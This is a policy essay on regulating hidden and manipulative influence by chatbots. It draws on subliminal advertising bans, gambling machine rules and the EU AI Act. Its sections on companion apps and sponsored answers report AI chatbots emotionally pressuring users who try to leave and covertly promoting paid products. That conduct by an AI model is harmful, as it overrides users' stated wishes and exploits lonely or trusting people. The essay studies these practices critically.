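*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald et al., 1991) tested commercial tapes whose makers claimed that hidden messages improved memory or self-esteem. The 237 participants each wanted one of these improvements. Some of the labels were switched, so a person who believed the tape was for memory might be listening to one for self-esteem. Neither the participants nor the experimenters dealing with them knew which tape was which. After a month of use as the makers recommended, neither tape had produced its advertised effect. Participants improved somewhat on both measures whichever tape they used. The label had more influence than the hidden message, since more than a third of participants believed they had improved in the area the label named.

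Flashing brand names has worked a little better. *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) tested whether a flashed name could affect a choice of drink. In the first experiment, 61 participants watched strings of capital Bs on a screen and counted how often a lower-case b appeared. During the task, the screen flashed "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each, while a control group saw a meaningless string of letters instead. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice only if they were thirsty. A second experiment with 105 people, half of whom ate a salty sweet beforehand, had the same result.

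*Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) had reported a consistent result. Hidden words about thirst affected the behaviour of thirsty people and made a drink advertisement more persuasive to them. In both sets of experiments, the message worked on a want the person already had.

The Lipton result was open to doubt. Participants chose a drink on a screen but never drank it, and 23 milliseconds is long enough for some people to notice a word. Karremans and colleagues also used a separate group of people to check whether the name was visible. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009) tried to correct these weaknesses in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*. Their 64 participants played a computer game while one of two invented logos flashed for 10 milliseconds at a time. During breaks they could eat dextrose tablets, which people take to help them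 concentrate, from two bowls bearing the logos. Tired participants ate more tablets from the bowl with the logo they had been shown, but rested participants did not. Each participant then took a test of whether they could tell the logos apart.

*Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, a more recent conference presentation by Huestegge, reported two experiments. Some results of the first, with 230 people, hinted at an effect. The second, with 146 people whom the experimenters had made as thirsty as they could, found no effect. Together, these experiments had more than twice as many participants as the two Lipton experiments, so it is uncertain whether even the narrow effect on thirsty people is real.

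The effects of subliminal messages are also brief. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, showed people a brand logo for 17 milliseconds and then asked them to decide whether a string of letters was a word. Five seconds after the logo, they still recognised the matching brand name about 26 milliseconds faster than an unrelated one. Five seconds is a long time for such an effect to last in this research, but a quicker reaction does not show that people would buy the product. Greenwald told the University of Washington that no research had shown hidden images to have more than a brief influence.

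One experiment supports the argument from concealment more directly. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that researchers showed 173 students brand names for 17 milliseconds, and that those warned about the hidden advertising were better able to resist it. If this result is reliable, secrecy contributed to whatever effect the technique had.

### Banning something that barely works

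The evidence supports very little of what people feared in 1957. A hidden message may briefly push a thirsty person towards one brand of drink. Nobody has shown that it can make a reluctant person buy something or change a vote.

Schiller's note shows why it is risky to justify a ban by claiming large effects. Schiller cited claims that subliminal messages could cause neurosis and incite violence, and urged courts and legislators not to wait for definitive evidence. Most of those claims now look weak. The FCC's reason has held up much better because it never depended on them.

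Banning subliminal messages doesn't burden honest broadcasters, because they have no use for messages that nobody can see. A fairly weak reason is therefore enough to justify the ban, even if a sceptic objects that the trick is harmless and that the law panders to public fears and wastes officials' time. Almost every commercial chatbot, however, follows instructions that its users don't see, including the description of its character and many of its safety rules. A ban on everything hidden would forbid these too, so lawmakers would need to say which hidden things to forbid.

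Regulators have rarely had to enforce the broadcasting bans. The FCC made an exception in 1978 and allowed a station to flash a message at a murderer. Schiller records that the message was "Contact the chief" and that the murderer did not do so. Time reported that the station was apparently KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas. During the 2000 American presidential campaign, a Republican commercial about Al Gore's plan for prescription drugs showed the word "rats" for a fraction of a second. The FCC wrote to 217 television stations to ask whether they had known about it, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*, but it penalised none of them. Australia's regulator did find a breach in 2008, after Network Ten showed sponsors' logos for a single frame each during a music awards programme.

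There are probably so few cases because advertisers have better ways to spend their money than on subliminal messages, although the bans could also be deterring them. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the record about how well such a ban would work if the hidden technique were profitable, as hidden sponsorship in a chatbot might be.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the idea to software. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the four things a regulator has to establish to find a breach.

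For the prohibition to apply, the system must use a subliminal technique "beyond a person's consciousness", or a technique that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's original 2021 proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, but the later additions of manipulation and deception matter much more for chatbots. As an example of deception, the guidelines describe a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone. They also cover a system that has learned manipulative behaviour in training without anyone intending it, although "purposefully" seems to require human intent. This reading matters for sycophancy, which often arises this way. Courts may disagree with it, since the guidelines don't bind them.

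The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Making a person uneasy is not enough. Because the effect can meet this condition without the aim, a company can't escape the rule just by showing that it meant well.

The distortion must result from the system appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This test is hard to meet for a conversation that lasted three months, because an investigator would have to work out what the user would have done after a different conversation, or with no chatbot at all.

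Lastly, the decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble mentions important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, as well as harm that builds up over time. One example in the guidelines is a companion app that imitates human emotion, makes its users dependent and so contributes to suicidal behaviour. Another is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack.

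Unlike the broadcasting bans, the European prohibition requires significant harm. Under the guidelines, it does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. The FCC would object to a television programme that used the same techniques. European lawmakers adopted the vocabulary of the subliminal model but largely dropped its central claim that hidden influence is wrong whatever its effects.

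Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation so as to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. It applies even if the system uses no hidden technique. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. But they do not count loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", since anybody may experience it. They leave its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a), so a lonely adult would have to show that the chatbot used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

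The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, but they dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk systems and did not change the wording of either prohibition. National authorities enforce both prohibitions, and many member states were late in naming those authorities. Italy fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025 under data protection law, which doesn't require proof that anyone's decision changed.

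Scholars have criticised the word "subliminal" since the first draft. In a 2023 paper, *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Juan Pablo Bermúdez, Rune Nyrup and colleagues argued that the narrow meaning, a stimulus too brief or faint to perceive, leaves out most of the ways AI might influence people without their knowledge. They proposed a wider definition, under which a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs.

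The narrow meaning of "subliminal" is almost useless for chatbots, because users can read every word of a reply. The wider meaning applies to chatbots more easily, but it is too broad on its own. Few people know how a novel or a well-lit shop influences them, and even fewer could describe its effects on their values. A ban on influence whose workings people don't understand would cover most of ordinary life. Requiring distortion and harm as well would exempt most of it, but then those requirements would determine what is banned, and a company would learn very little from the word "subliminal" about what to avoid.

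### A hidden sponsor

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend running shoes, and it suggests a pair without disclosing that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. This is a clear case of concealment because the user can read the whole reply but does not know the one fact that would make them read it differently.

The closest precedent for regulating a chatbot's undisclosed advertising is the rule that American stations must say when someone has paid for material that they broadcast, and name the payer. The FCC's manual gives the reason, that "members of the public should know who is trying to persuade them". This rule is milder than the treatment of subliminal messages, since a station can still broadcast the material if it makes the announcement. The rule applies to broadcasters, but general consumer law in both the United States and the European Union can cover undisclosed advertising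 by a chatbot. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act probably doesn't cover it in most cases, because the harm must be significant, and a bad purchase such as an unsuitable pair of shoes is too minor.

Chatbot companies have so far mostly chosen to label their advertising. Perplexity, an AI search service, began showing suggested follow-up questions marked "sponsored" in late 2024. When OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it put them in a labelled space below the answer and said that advertisers could not influence the answer. This separation resembles the old one between programmes and commercials. But users have to trust the company that the answer is unaffected, because they can't compare it with the one they would have received if nobody had paid.

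People are poor at spotting advertising inside a chatbot's answers. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies and tested it on 179 people. *GenAI Advertising* (2024) reported that participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. The chatbot had a clickable disclosure, but participants tended to type requests to change their advertising settings instead.

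A larger study casts doubt on labels as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. About 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted those books, compared with 22% when the search engine displayed them prominently. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

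The stakes were low, since the worst outcome was a disappointing e-book, and people may be warier with their own money. Still, the result fits the subliminal model poorly. If the chatbot's power came from secrecy, the label should have removed much of it, as the warning did for the students who saw flashed brand names. Perhaps people overlooked the label. Or perhaps a fluent recommendation persuades even people who know who paid for it, in which case disclosure would respect their right to know but do little to protect them. Supporters of the model can accept this, because they object to secrecy rather than to successful persuasion, but a legislator who wants people to buy fewer sponsored products would need a measure other than disclosure.

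### A secret instruction

A company can also tell a chatbot to promote an opinion. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and afterwards began publishing them. Users noticed the change because it was clumsy. A slight bias in every answer about immigration would have been much harder to notice.

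Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested something close to this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue the assistant's side in their text, and their answers to a later survey also moved in that direction. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased.

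The argument against hidden influence fits this case at least as well as it fits the hidden sponsor. Unlike newspaper readers, who usually know their paper's politics, users of such a chatbot do not know what it favours. But the law is weaker here. Consumer law deals with what people buy, and Article 5(1)(a) requires harm that can be traced to a person, which is hard to show when the harm is a changed opinion. In the United States, a company's choice of what its chatbot should favour may also be protected speech.

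Disclosure is also harder to design for a model's leanings than for sponsorship, which involves a named sponsor and a contract. A leaning may come from an explicit instruction, the company's choice of training data, or the people who rated the model's replies. The company may not know about a leaning that came from the data or the raters. A workable rule would probably start by requiring operators to tell users about deliberate instructions to promote a product, candidate or opinion. It could exempt instructions about tone or safety.

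### An open argument

Suppose a user who opposes a carbon tax asks a chatbot to make the best case for one. The chatbot gives accurate evidence and good replies to each objection, and the user comes to support the tax. The company has no sponsor and has given the chatbot no secret instruction, so the subliminal model gives no reason to forbid this. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban likewise does not cover persuasion that is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. Both conclusions hold however persuasive the chatbot is, so anyone who believes that a machine should not be allowed to win arguments with millions of people needs another reason.

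The case for forbidding hidden influence is less clear when a chatbot chooses its arguments using what it remembers about the user. Somebody may know they are hearing an argument for a carbon tax without knowing that the chatbot picked the version most likely to appeal to a worried parent. Human speakers also adapt to their audience, usually without saying so, which makes it hard to call all tailoring deceptive. Users have a stronger ground for complaint when the chatbot uses private information they gave for another purpose, and a company could disclose that use.

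### What companion apps hide, and what they show

Companion apps combine hidden and open influence. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by following a script through each app, from opening an account to cancelling a subscription. In the later stages, two researchers independently recorded each app's features. Across the five apps, they found 87 cases in which the design misled users or withheld or delayed information, and disagreed about only four. The cases included misleading claims about what the app could do.

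Linky users also received unprompted messages from characters that looked like other people. Someone who replies thinking a person wrote to them is in much the same position as the reader of the sponsored recommendation, and a rule against hidden influence would apply for the same reason.

Such a rule would not affect many features of these apps. Linky sets its users new tasks every day and has a game centre with slot machines. Replika's character keeps a diary and lives in a room that the user can decorate. Users can see these features, and many like them, so a company could disclose every sponsor and every instruction and still have a product that people find very hard to stop using.

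## The case for rules on the machine itself: the gambling machine model

Gambling law deals with products that people find hard to stop using even when nothing is hidden from them. It does this by requiring changes to the machine. If a design produces compulsion, it weakens the self-restraint that a rule aimed at the user would rely on. Similarly, factory inspectors don't accept a sign telling workers to be careful in place of a guard on a saw.

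This argument depends on evidence that the machine's design contributes to the harm, since otherwise the rules would only inconvenience people whose problems have other causes. Supporters also have to justify applying the rules to the majority of players, who never come to harm. They usually argue that the rules barely affect these players, because someone who plays for ten minutes on a night out hardly notices a lower maximum stake. That reasoning works well for slot machines, but it is less clear that it works for chatbots.

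### How a slot machine holds a player

The oldest evidence concerns random payouts. In experiments that Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner published in 1957, hungry pigeons pecked a disc to get grain. When the grain came after a fixed number of pecks, the birds paused after each reward. When it came after an unpredictable number, they pecked fast and almost without pausing. Skinner compared this unpredictable schedule to a slot machine. But randomness can't be the whole explanation for why people play slot machines for hours, because a weekly lottery also pays out at random and people don't play it that way.

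Speed is the obvious difference. In 2006 Robert Ladouceur and Serge Sévigny gave people a video lottery game that took either 5 or 15 seconds a round. People with the faster game played more rounds and were worse at estimating how many they had played. They did not lose more control over their time or money, although a short laboratory session is a poor test of that.

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two matching symbols with the third just above the line. Luke Clark and colleagues reported in 2009 that people on a simplified slot machine found near misses less pleasant than other losses but wanted to continue more after them. This happened only if the players had chosen the winning symbol themselves. In a 2003 experiment by Denis Côté and colleagues, players who had seen near misses went on to play a third more games than players who had not. However, in 2020 Jeffrey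 Pisklak and colleagues reviewed this research and ran new experiments with pigeons and people. They found little support for the idea that near misses prolong play, which leaves this mechanism with the weakest evidence of the four.

The fourth mechanism is the loss disguised as a win. A player bets 1p on each of 20 lines and one line pays 8p. The machine plays its winning tune, although the player has just lost 12p. In 2010, Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much novice players sweated and found that their bodies reacted to these losses much as they did to real wins. Players also tend to remember these losses as wins. In a later experiment by the same group, players largely stopped making this mistake when the machine played an unpleasant sound instead of the winning tune.

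*Addiction by Design* (2012) draws on the years the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Many of the heavy gamblers she met had come to play to stay in what they called "the zone", where they forgot time and their worries, rather than to win. Some resented a jackpot because it interrupted them. The industry measured success by "time on device", so designers replaced levers with buttons, made seats more comfortable, and moved from rare large prizes towards frequent small ones.

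Schüll quotes an official at IGT, a large manufacturer, who said the designers thought about beating competitors and not about addiction. She did not find that designers set out to create addicts, but they kept the features that increased revenue, and these held some players for longer than the players wanted. Her interviews can't show how common this is, because she sought out people who were badly affected. But the interviews show why a regulator might prefer a rule about the design to one about the designer's intentions.

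### Writing the rule into the machine

Regulators begin with a written technical standard. Many use GLI-11, from the private testing company Gaming Laboratories International, and add their own requirements. Nevada, for instance, requires a machine to return at least 75% of stakes over the long run. Before installation, a laboratory tests whether the random number generator is random and calculates the return to player from the size and probability of each prize. Once the laboratory has approved a version, inspectors can compare its digital signature with that of the software on the casino floor.

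Such a standard can cover subtle features. In the late 1980s Nevada's regulators found that a manufacturer called Universal had programmed machines to select a losing result and then display it as a near miss more often than would happen by chance, and they ruled against the practice. But a rule against one technique may still allow a similar one. The regulators continued to let manufacturers give extra weight to the blank spaces beside the jackpot symbol, which also produces more near misses than a player would expect from looking at the reels.

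Limits on stake and speed are blunter, and easier to defend, because their effect on a player's losses is simple arithmetic:

expected hourly loss = stake × plays per hour × (1 − return to player)

Until 2019, British betting shops had terminals on which a customer could stake £100 on roulette every 20 seconds. Roulette with a single zero returns 97.3% of stakes on average. At 180 plays an hour, a customer staking £100 each time would stake £18,000 and could expect to lose 2.7% of it, or £486. With a maximum stake of £2, the same customer would stake £360 and could expect to lose £9.72.

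The figure is an average for somebody who plays at the limit without stopping. Most customers staked far less than £100, and the result of any single hour depends mostly on luck. By the same formula, an online slot at £5 a spin, with a spin every 2.5 seconds and a return of 95%, has an expected loss of £360 an hour, so a low stake protects a player much less if the game is fast.

Experiments on real machines suggest that the maximum bet matters most. Louise Sharpe and colleagues (2005) modified machines in Sydney clubs and hotels and observed several hundred people playing them. People lost less and played for less time when the maximum bet was one Australian dollar instead of ten. Slowing the reels from 3.5 seconds to 5 had no clear benefit, though slowing them further might have helped.

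### Britain and Norway

Britain cut the maximum stake on its betting-shop terminals from £100 to £2 in April 2019. Within days, the bookmakers Betfred and Paddy Power introduced roulette-like games that fell outside the machine rules, with stakes of up to £500. They withdrew the games after the regulator, the Gambling Commission, objected. Takings from machine roulette collapsed, and William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. Some customers moved to the £2 slot games on the same terminals. It is hard to say how many moved to online casinos, because the pandemic closed the shops less than a year later and pushed people towards online gambling anyway.

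The online rules came later. Since 2021 an online slot in Britain must take at least 2.5 seconds per spin, may not spin automatically, and may not present a payout no bigger than the stake as a win. In January 2025 the Commission extended the autoplay ban to other online casino games. A £5 limit on each online slot spin followed in April, and a £2 limit for players aged 18 to 24 in May. Industry revenue from online slots kept growing in the following months. The limits affect a fairly small number of people who stake large sums, so growth in total revenue doesn't show that the limits failed. It also doesn't show whether those people lost less, or whether they went to unlicensed sites.

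Norway went further, and its results are more informative. It banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and removed the machines in July 2007. Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow compared school surveys from before and after the banknote ban and found that teenagers played slot machines about a fifth less often after it. Ingeborg Lund questioned adult slot machine players before and after the removal and found that they gambled less and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, with little sign that they had switched to other games. The state-owned company Norsk Tipping later installed replacement terminals that require a personal card, cap each player's losses and enforce a break after an hour.

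Displacement may have taken longer. University of Bergen surveys found that the share of Norwegians with a gambling problem rose from 0.9% in 2015 to 1.4% in 2019, while foreign online casinos were advertising heavily to them, and fell to 0.6% in 2022. Norway could also collect every machine in the country and hand the business to a state monopoly, which no chatbot regulator can do. So its experience is good evidence that availability and design affect how much people gamble, but weaker evidence that a rule about one feature would be enough.

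### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People who apply this model to chatbots point to random gifts, streaks that reward daily use, unprompted notifications, and instant replies at any hour. Some of these features come directly from gambling and games, like the slot machines in the companion app Linky. The best-studied feature is the companion's reply when the user tries to leave, which has no close counterpart in a casino.

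De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. They searched for 60 farewell expressions in three sets of conversations. About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained at least one. The share was about 12% both for Flourish, a wellness app, and for an earlier week-long experiment with an AI companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to tell the company that they are about to leave.

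The researchers then audited six apps and collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each. A language model played the user, saying goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, pressing the user with questions and role-playing physical restraint.

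These figures don't prove that the companies wrote the pleas on purpose. On several of the apps the researchers picked popular characters, and Character.ai's users create characters themselves, so a character may grab the user's arm because its author wrote the story that way. Under the gambling model, the companies' intent matters much less than the fact that the replies are common after only four exchanges and that a company can build a companion without them, as Flourish shows.

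To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then had to send a goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers varied only Jessie's reply to the goodbye.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell (control group) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
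| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The largest reported increase was 14-fold, but the control group sent almost no messages, so the multiple exaggerates the effect. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds.

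Participants' questionnaires pointed to curiosity after the hint and anger after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Anger led people to write more, apparently to tell Jessie off, but not to stay longer. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant kept reassuring Jessie that it had been "more than enough". People evidently apply the manners of human goodbyes to software, which gives the software a way to keep them engaged that a slot machine lacks.

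The experiment has two important weaknesses. Participants were paid to chat with an unfamiliar companion and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel more guilt, which played no detectable part here, or might have learned to ignore the pleas. Most of the other messages also invited a reply, while the friendly farewell did not, so some of the difference may come from people's ordinary habit of answering. Another control group that received a harmless question would have helped separate this habit from the effect of manipulation.

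In a final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say that they felt manipulated, would stop using the app, and would criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. Competition might therefore drive out these messages without any law. It is less likely to drive out the hint at one more thing, which kept people chatting longest and drew a negative reaction in only 4% of the conversations the researchers read.

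### Unpredictable rewards

Some American legislators have tried to apply the idea of random payouts directly to AI companions. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank wary of technology regulation, describes an earlier New York bill, A6767. It would have required operators to take "reasonable steps" to stop a companion from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more engagement. An early version of SB 243, California's 2025 law on companions, had similar wording, which legislators removed before passing the bill. The list of twelve features that New York forbade for minors in October 2026 does not mention unpredictable rewards.

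The wording works well for tokens, gifts and virtual prizes, which a company hands out according to a program, but badly for conversation. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same message can get a dull reply one day and a touching one the next. If a touching reply counts as a reward, nearly every chatbot breaks the rule, and if it doesn't, the rule leaves out what companion users value most. The ban on "encouraging increased engagement" is broader still, since even a good language tutor encourages a pupil to come back tomorrow.

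ITIF was fairly sympathetic to this part of the bill. It compared chatbot rewards to loot boxes (video game purchases with random contents) and called rules on reward systems much more reasonable than a ban on use by minors. The comparison is good when users pay for the rewards. A companion app that sells a mystery gift from the user's virtual girlfriend is running a small lottery, and a legislature could regulate that sale without regulating the chatbot's conversation.

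### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader measure, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Together with the proposed KIDS Act, it would put the term "addictive design" into the binding provisions of an EU law for the first time (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

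The proposal covers chatbots, including those that adults use. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, and lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions". Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), drawing on the leaked draft, describes this last category more fully as AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage the user to keep interacting. Companies would have to let users switch such features off.

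An off switch is an odd remedy for compulsion because it relies on the compulsive user to choose it. Britain did not let betting-shop customers decide whether the £2 limit applied to them. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. She expects the switches to work like cookie banners, which annoy people into accepting whatever the company prefers. The evidence on warnings and limits bears on whether people would use the switches, but by the gambling model's reasoning the Commission should have required the features to be off by default.

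The switch that turns off the simulated relationship makes some sense in a general assistant, where a user may only want help with a spreadsheet. In a companion app, that relationship is the product, so turning it off is more or less the same as deleting the app, which users can already do.

Other parts of the proposal may matter more for companions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which European consumer law protects from unfair influence. A plea that keeps somebody chatting could therefore be unlawful even if they never spend anything. The proposal would also ban ten deceptive designs outright, so regulators would not have to prove in each case that they were unfair. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists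 the ten from the draft, including constant pressure to change a choice the user has already made and notifications that falsely suggest someone has been in touch. Linky's messages from characters that look like other people seem to fit the description of false notifications. The ban on pressure might cover a companion that begs a user three times to stay, but perhaps not one that begs once.

The proposal might also help lonely adults, whom the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act largely left out. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would recognise vulnerability caused by a "specific misfortune or circumstance", but only one grave enough to impair the person's judgement. That might include a recent bereavement but probably not ordinary loneliness.

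The rules closest to gambling law concern purchases. Games could not sell anyone under 18 loot boxes or items that help a player win, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) reports that adults could switch loot boxes off under the leaked draft. Sellers would have to show the real-money price of anything sold for virtual currency. If a product is aimed at minors, or the seller knows that minors use it, the seller would also have to disable paid virtual currencies for minors unless a parent approved. If the pricing rule covers companion apps as well as games, an app like Maoxiang could not price a story chapter only in "cat food".

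The Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread across the Union. In coordinated cases, national authorities would need the power to fine a company at least 4% of its turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if they can't establish the turnover.

The day after the Commission published its proposal, ITIF (2026) called addictive design a "made-up category". It argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission had cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could equally describe books or television. The first point is a real difference from gambling, since psychiatrists have recognised a gambling disorder since 1980. Chatbot addiction isn't a recognised diagnosis either, although a legislator who calls a chatbot addictive implies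 that it is.

The comparison with books is weaker, because even a gripping novel doesn't change when the reader wants to stop. More than half the time, PolyBuzz and Talkie responded to a stated wish to leave by trying to keep the user talking. A regulator can object to that without deciding whether anybody is addicted.

### What has no counterpart in a chatbot

Rules about particular features carry over to chatbots fairly well. The clearest case is goodbyes. A standard could prohibit a chatbot, in its first reply after a user says they are leaving, from asking them to stay, expressing hurt or withholding information to arouse curiosity. De Freitas and colleagues have already more or less written the test for such replies, and their two raters agreed on nearly every one. The standard would need a safety exception, because when someone who has been talking about suicide says "goodbye", the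 chatbot should keep them talking and direct them to help.

Notifications are even easier to regulate. A regulator can count them, limit the hours in which they arrive, and forbid messages in which a character claims to be lonely. A law could also target paid affection by banning apps from making a character colder until the user pays, or from selling affection in packages with random contents. These rules would take little away from someone who simply enjoys the app.

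But companies would look for features the rules don't cover, as the bookmakers did in 2019. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a fixed list of banned designs will always be out of date. The European proposal would let the Commission add to the list without new legislation, which is quicker but gives companies less certainty about what they may build.

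The larger difficulty is that a chatbot has nothing like a stake or a return to player. Gambling regulators can use a formula to calculate a player's expected losses before anyone uses a machine. A user with a flat subscription to a companion chatbot pays the same however many hours they spend with it. Regulators could measure time instead, and the Commission counted lost time when it estimated that its proposal would save consumers €13.7 billion a year. However, the software log doesn't show whether an hour with a companion was a loss to the user or the best hour of their day.

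Even where the loss of time is clear, it may be small. Suppose someone has ten conversations a day, says goodbye in 12% of them, and always gets the most effective reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested. At about 82 extra seconds per goodbye, that person would lose under two minutes a day. A heavy user who says goodbye in half of their conversations would lose about seven minutes. This rough estimate leaves out any effect that builds up over months, which nobody has measured in this way. Since a few minutes a day hardly compare with £486 an hour, the estimate suggests that the best reason to ban these replies is that they override what the user has just said they want.

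Slot machine rules also do players little harm, because they mostly remove features that are of no use to them. No player is worse off when a machine stops playing a winning tune after a loss. Warmth and memory, by contrast, are useful to people who talk to a conversational AI. Remembering that a user had an exam yesterday makes a companion both better company and harder to give up, and a tutor that forgets what a pupil found difficult is a worse tutor. Removing these features would deprive users, including those with few others to talk to, of much of what they came for.

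Limiting them by degree is also difficult. A lower stake always means a lower expected loss, so a legislature could choose a £2 limit without knowing exactly where harm begins. Nobody knows whether making a companion half as warm would halve the harm, or whether an isolated person would be better off with the less warm version. A regulator would have to find out how much warmth is harmful, and to whom, before setting a maximum.

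## The case for proof of safety before sale: the drug model

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the seller. A company with a new sleeping pill has to establish what dose works, whom the pill harms and how badly, and may not sell it until a regulator accepts the evidence. If nobody knows whether the pill is addictive, it stays off the market. Almost everywhere, a company can launch a companion chatbot without such evidence and keep selling it while others try to find out what a year of nightly conversation does to a lonely person.

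One argument for reversing this is that the company is best placed to do the research, because it designed the product, holds the records of how people use it and earns the money. Another is that a regulator that waits for evidence of harm must wait until people are harmed. The drawback is that people go without a good product while its maker tests it, and some small makers never finish testing. Drug regulators accept this because a bad medicine can kill and because trials usually give a clear answer about whether a medicine works. It is open to question whether either reason applies to chatbots.

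### How a medicine reaches the market

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. Selling an untested medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. The following year Congress required evidence of safety. In 1962 it also required evidence of effectiveness, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women had taken mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

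Companies test drugs in stages so that few people take a drug while its effects are least certain. After tests on animals, a phase 1 trial gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. A phase 2 trial gives it to up to several hundred patients. A phase 3 trial usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) puts the whole process at about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices. If a chatbot had started a nine-year process when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would reach the public in late 2031.

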